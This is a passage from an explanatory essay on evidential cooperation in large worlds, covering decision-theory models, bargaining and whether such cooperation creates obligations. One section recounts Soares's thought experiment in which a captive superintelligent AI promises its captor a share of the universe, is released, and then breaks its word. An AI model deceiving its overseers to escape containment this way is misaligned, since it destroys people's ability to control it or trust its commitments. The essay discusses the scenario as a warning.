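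4. So both give.

The proof works only because each agent knows the other's decision rule. Nobody on Earth knows the decision rule of anyone in a distant galaxy, so Oesterheld relies on similar reasoning alone.

### Cooperation in a very large universe

If the universe extends far beyond the part we can see, as several theories in physics imply, it probably contains a vast number of intelligent beings, and some of them may think about choices like Anna's much as we do. Oesterheld argues that if we promote their values when doing so sets back our own only slightly, this is evidence that they promote ours. He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now usually called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL).

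In his simplest model, n agents all make the same choice, and each wants something different. An agent can produce b units for her own goals, or B units for each of k agents picked at random. If all of them give, each agent receives k gifts on average, worth k × B units in total, so she should give whenever k × B is more than b. If k is 1, she should help a stranger's goals whenever she can do more for them than for her own, which means she ends up giving her own goals no special weight even though she began by caring only about them.

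Oesterheld concludes that everyone who cooperates in this way should try to maximise the same weighted sum of all their goals. This would change what some altruists do. For example, someone who campaigns to spread her own values has evidence that people with rival values are campaigning too, and their efforts may cancel out. He recommends promoting moral reflection and tolerance of different values instead.

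He doesn't think this reasoning matters much between people on Earth. There are comparatively few of us, and we usually meet more than once, so ordinary rewards and punishments give us stronger reasons to cooperate.

### Are the links strong enough?

People on Earth are unlikely to be close copies of any agent they could trade with on the basis of similar reasoning. Even people who know each other may not reason alike. When Hofstadter tried a prisoner's dilemma on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected. Oesterheld replies that weak correlations between agents' decisions can add up. If our cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, we can expect ten million more of them to cooperate.

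However, some of the agents linked to Anna will share her goal, and when they give, they produce less of what she wants. Suppose a billion people share Anna's goal and another billion share Beth's, and each can keep or give as before. Let s be the probability that someone with Anna's goal is linked to her, and r the same probability for someone with Beth's. If Anna gives, the effects on her goal are:

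- **People with her goal:** a loss of 2 × s billion units.
- **People with Beth's goal:** a gain of 6 × r billion units.

The 2 units Anna herself gives up hardly matter. Giving is worthwhile if r is more than a third of s, however small both are. If both are 1%, she gains 60 million units and loses 20 million. If s is 10% and r is 1%, she gains 60 million and loses 200 million, so she should keep her 2 units.

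*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model. Cooperation is worthwhile only if what other kinds of agents give outweighs what agents of one's own kind give up, with each side weighted by how common one expects those agents to be. So a large universe makes up for weak links, but not if they are much weaker between people with different values than between people who share values.

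DiGiovanni argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025) that they plausibly are. Jim Buhler had made a similar case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), which discusses whether ECL should affect which causes people support, though Buhler considers DiGiovanni's version better. Buhler thinks two people's choices can be linked only if both accept a suitable decision theory, form beliefs in compatible ways and have seen compatible evidence. Buhler compares someone after lunch with herself before lunch and with a randomly chosen cooperator elsewhere in the universe. If her choice is linked to either of theirs, it is surely more likely to be linked to her earlier self's. People who are this similar usually share genes or experiences, which also shape what they value.

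Oesterheld answers that a decision theory is abstract enough for very different minds to use. This shows that such links are possible, but not that they are common. No one can yet measure r and s well enough to compare them.

### What do distant agents want?

Anna knew that Beth valued art, but we don't know what agents in other galaxies value. Oesterheld suggests that evolution may provide some clues. He also argues that ignorance doesn't justify favouring our own values, because we don't know how common those are either. People on Earth want many different things, and no one has much reason to think that her own goals are the most widespread. We could also leave the details to our descendants, who may know more.

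Buhler answers that knowing what cooperators generally value would not be enough, because Anna gains only if she helps people whose choices are linked to hers, and their values may be unusual. If she guesses wrong, she gives something up and gains nothing. If only one gift in four is something a linked agent wants, the average gift is worth 1.5 units but requires her to give up 2, so Anna would lose by giving even if everyone reasoned exactly as she does.

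Buhler accepts ECL in theory but concludes that people should generally keep pursuing their own goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation where some of the work on ECL was done, says in its *Overview* that ECL is not currently one of its priorities.

### Dividing the gain

Anna and Beth were in symmetrical positions, so it was clear that each should give. Now suppose Anna's gift is worth 9 units to Beth instead of 6, and everything else stays the same. If both give, Anna gains 4 units and Beth gains 7. Anna could equalize their expected gains by giving with a probability of only 8/11. On average, she would then gain 6 − 2 × 8/11 units and Beth would gain 9 × 8/11 − 2, both about 4.5.

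Treutlein therefore treats ECL as a bargaining problem. One well-known answer is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the players' gains. If both always give, the product is 4 × 7 = 28. If their gains are equal, it is about 21, so under the Nash solution Anna always gives. An advantage of this solution is that nobody has to decide how much art is worth a given reduction in suffering. Treutlein thinks distant agents might settle on it without communicating, because it follows from plausible principles and so stands out from the alternatives. Anna may prefer the rule that equalises gains, but if she picks whichever rule favours her, Beth will presumably do the same.

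One remaining difficulty is that the players' gains depend on what would have happened without the deal, which is unclear because Anna and Beth never negotiate. A group of players may also do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only with each other. Sometimes two players who cooperate make a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

Uncertainty reduces the gains from trade. In one of Treutlein's examples, two kinds of agents both get diminishing returns from extra resources. The gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability an agent assigns to others being of the other kind. If that probability halves, about a quarter of the gains remain, because the agent both gives less and expects less in return. The gains shrink more slowly if returns diminish faster.

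In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden considers unequal cases and looks for a joint policy that every participant expects to benefit from and that divides the gains fairly. To find one, he has to estimate how much each participant thinks her own choice influences the others'. So participants who disagree about how closely they are linked may also disagree about what share is fair.

### Why reasoning alike doesn't make agents kind

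Soares has warned against expecting followers of FDT to be friendly, even to each other. They cooperate when doing so gets them more of what they want. If someone fills box B in Newcomb's problem without predicting their choice, they take both boxes. If they play a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, they normally defect, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever they do.

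His main example is a superintelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips. Its captor offers to release it if it will leave half the universe to humanity. She can't follow its reasoning in detail, but thinks there is a 50% chance that it will keep the bargain. This would give humanity a quarter of the universe on average, so she lets it out. Once free, the AI has no reason to keep the bargain. She couldn't tell whether it would betray her, so she would have released it either way, and keeping the bargain would lose it half its paperclips.

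The hitchhiker was in the same position when the driver couldn't tell who was lying. Even if the AI and the woman both accept FDT, her decision to release it doesn't depend on what it will do once it is free. In the terms of the earlier example, r is close to zero. To make a real bargain, she would have to understand its mind well enough to release it only if it would keep its word. Soares suspects that anyone who could do this could instead build an AI that wanted to help people.

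He also considers whether kind beings elsewhere might offer the AI paperclips to spare us. They would have to offer more than it could make from the resources it left us, and he expects they could usually do more good by using their own resources somewhere else.

### Norms among strangers

Critch is more hopeful, partly because he thinks a civilisation that wanted to deal with others it could never meet would do better to ask what most of them would accept than to look at separate bargains. He expects such civilisations to arrive at some general norms, and thinks human moral philosophy has been working on roughly the same task.

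He thinks the most likely norms concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden or the border of a country. "Get my consent before entering my home" is a better candidate than "follow this season's fashions", because beings almost anywhere will have boundaries they want others to respect. By the same norm, visitors from another planet should get our consent before they come here.

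Dai asked why civilisations would adopt norms like these instead of merging their goals into a single utility function. He also thought that most of the agents in such a society might be AIs that did not end up with the goals their makers intended. Critch replied that merging is risky because others could exaggerate how strongly they want things. Before merging, each side would need rules about whether to merge and on what terms, so questions about boundaries come first. Another reader wondered why aliens would respect our boundaries when humans currently have little to offer them.

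Soares and Critch make different assumptions about what happens to an agent who exploits the weak. Suppose the agent gains g by doing so, but raises by q the probability that other agents refuse to deal with it, which would lose it benefits worth L. It should then hold back only if q × L is greater than g. Soares assumes that few powerful agents would refuse for this reason, and that g can be as large as half the universe. Critch assumes that many civilisations think about which norms the others would accept, that most of them will think of the same simple norms, and that some will refuse to trade with those who break them.

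Critch and Soares disagree less than this suggests. Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically, and says they won't solve AI safety. Soares accepts that if most agents with something to offer would punish exploitation, an FDT agent would avoid it. Either way, a norm protects weak agents only if enough strong agents support it.

### Those who cannot return a favour

Being weak doesn't by itself exclude anyone from this kind of cooperation. Oesterheld describes a long line of people who reason alike, each of whom can either take $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can repay the person before her. But if they don't know their places in the line, each has reason to give, because the person before her is probably doing the same. If they do know their places and aren't updateless, the first person gains nothing by giving, so she keeps her $2. The second can foresee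 this and keeps hers too, and so on down the line. Similarly, a powerful civilisation that finds a primitive one may have reason to spare it, since a still more powerful civilisation may be making the same decision about the first.

The primitive civilisation gains this protection because its members would reason the same way if they were the stronger side. Infants and animals don't reason about such choices. If Anna gives up 2 units to help an infant, nothing in the infant's mind makes it more likely that anyone will help Anna. Oesterheld concludes that ECL gives cooperators no reason to help anyone who doesn't take part, including young children, animals and even adults who follow CDT, no matter how much they suffer. He cares about all of them for reasons other than ECL.

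Infants might be included by an argument that runs across generations. Every adult was once helpless and depended on people who chose to look after her. If her parents' choice came from the same procedure as hers, an updateless agent may have reason to look after infants too. But this argument gives an infant who will die young a claim only because adults can't tell her apart from infants who will grow up. It gives animals no claim, since no adult human was ever in an animal's place.

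Infants and animals can still benefit if someone in the exchange cares about them. If Beth valued animal welfare instead of art, Anna would have reason to produce 6 units of it. As with art, she would lose that reason if Beth lost interest. If Beth instead enjoyed animals' suffering and Anna had no conflicting goal, Anna would have the same reason to hurt them. To rule this out, we need a way to decide which goals deserve no weight, and the theory of cooperation doesn't provide one.

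The exchange can also include beings to whom most people would think we owe nothing. Oesterheld imagines a man, Luca, who believes that some universes are purely computational and that no computer could be conscious. Luca thinks the inhabitants of these universes feel nothing, but he also thinks they reason about choices as he does and have goals he could further. According to ECL, he has reason to help them but no reason to help a child who can't yet reason.

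### Is this an obligation?

Oesterheld reports that Drescher sees this kind of cooperation as the basis of morality and as a way to derive what we ought to do from what is the case. Oesterheld disagrees, because the agent already has goals and only discovers a better way to pursue them. He compares the agent to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because the authorities punish anyone who doesn't.

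If r is above one third, Anna ought to give in the sense that keeping everything would be a mistake by her own standards. That doesn't by itself mean she owes Beth anything. When we owe someone something, they can usually complain if we don't provide it, and they can often release us from the obligation. Anna's calculation doesn't entitle Beth to do either. Anna should keep her 10 units if she reasonably estimates r at 0.3, and give if she later raises her estimate to 0.35, even if nothing has changed about Beth, what she wants or how much Anna could help her.

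Many people accept a principle of fairness, on which those who benefit from others' cooperation should do their share. This principle would give Beth a better complaint. If Beth gives and Anna keeps, Anna ends up with 16 units and Beth with 8, and Beth can object that Anna took advantage of her. Anna might answer that she never asked for Beth's help, but they would then be arguing about what Anna owes Beth, and the word "obligation" fits a duty of this kind. But Anna could accept FDT and still reject the principle of fairness. Someone who accepts the principle would also need another reason to care for an infant who has never done anything for them.
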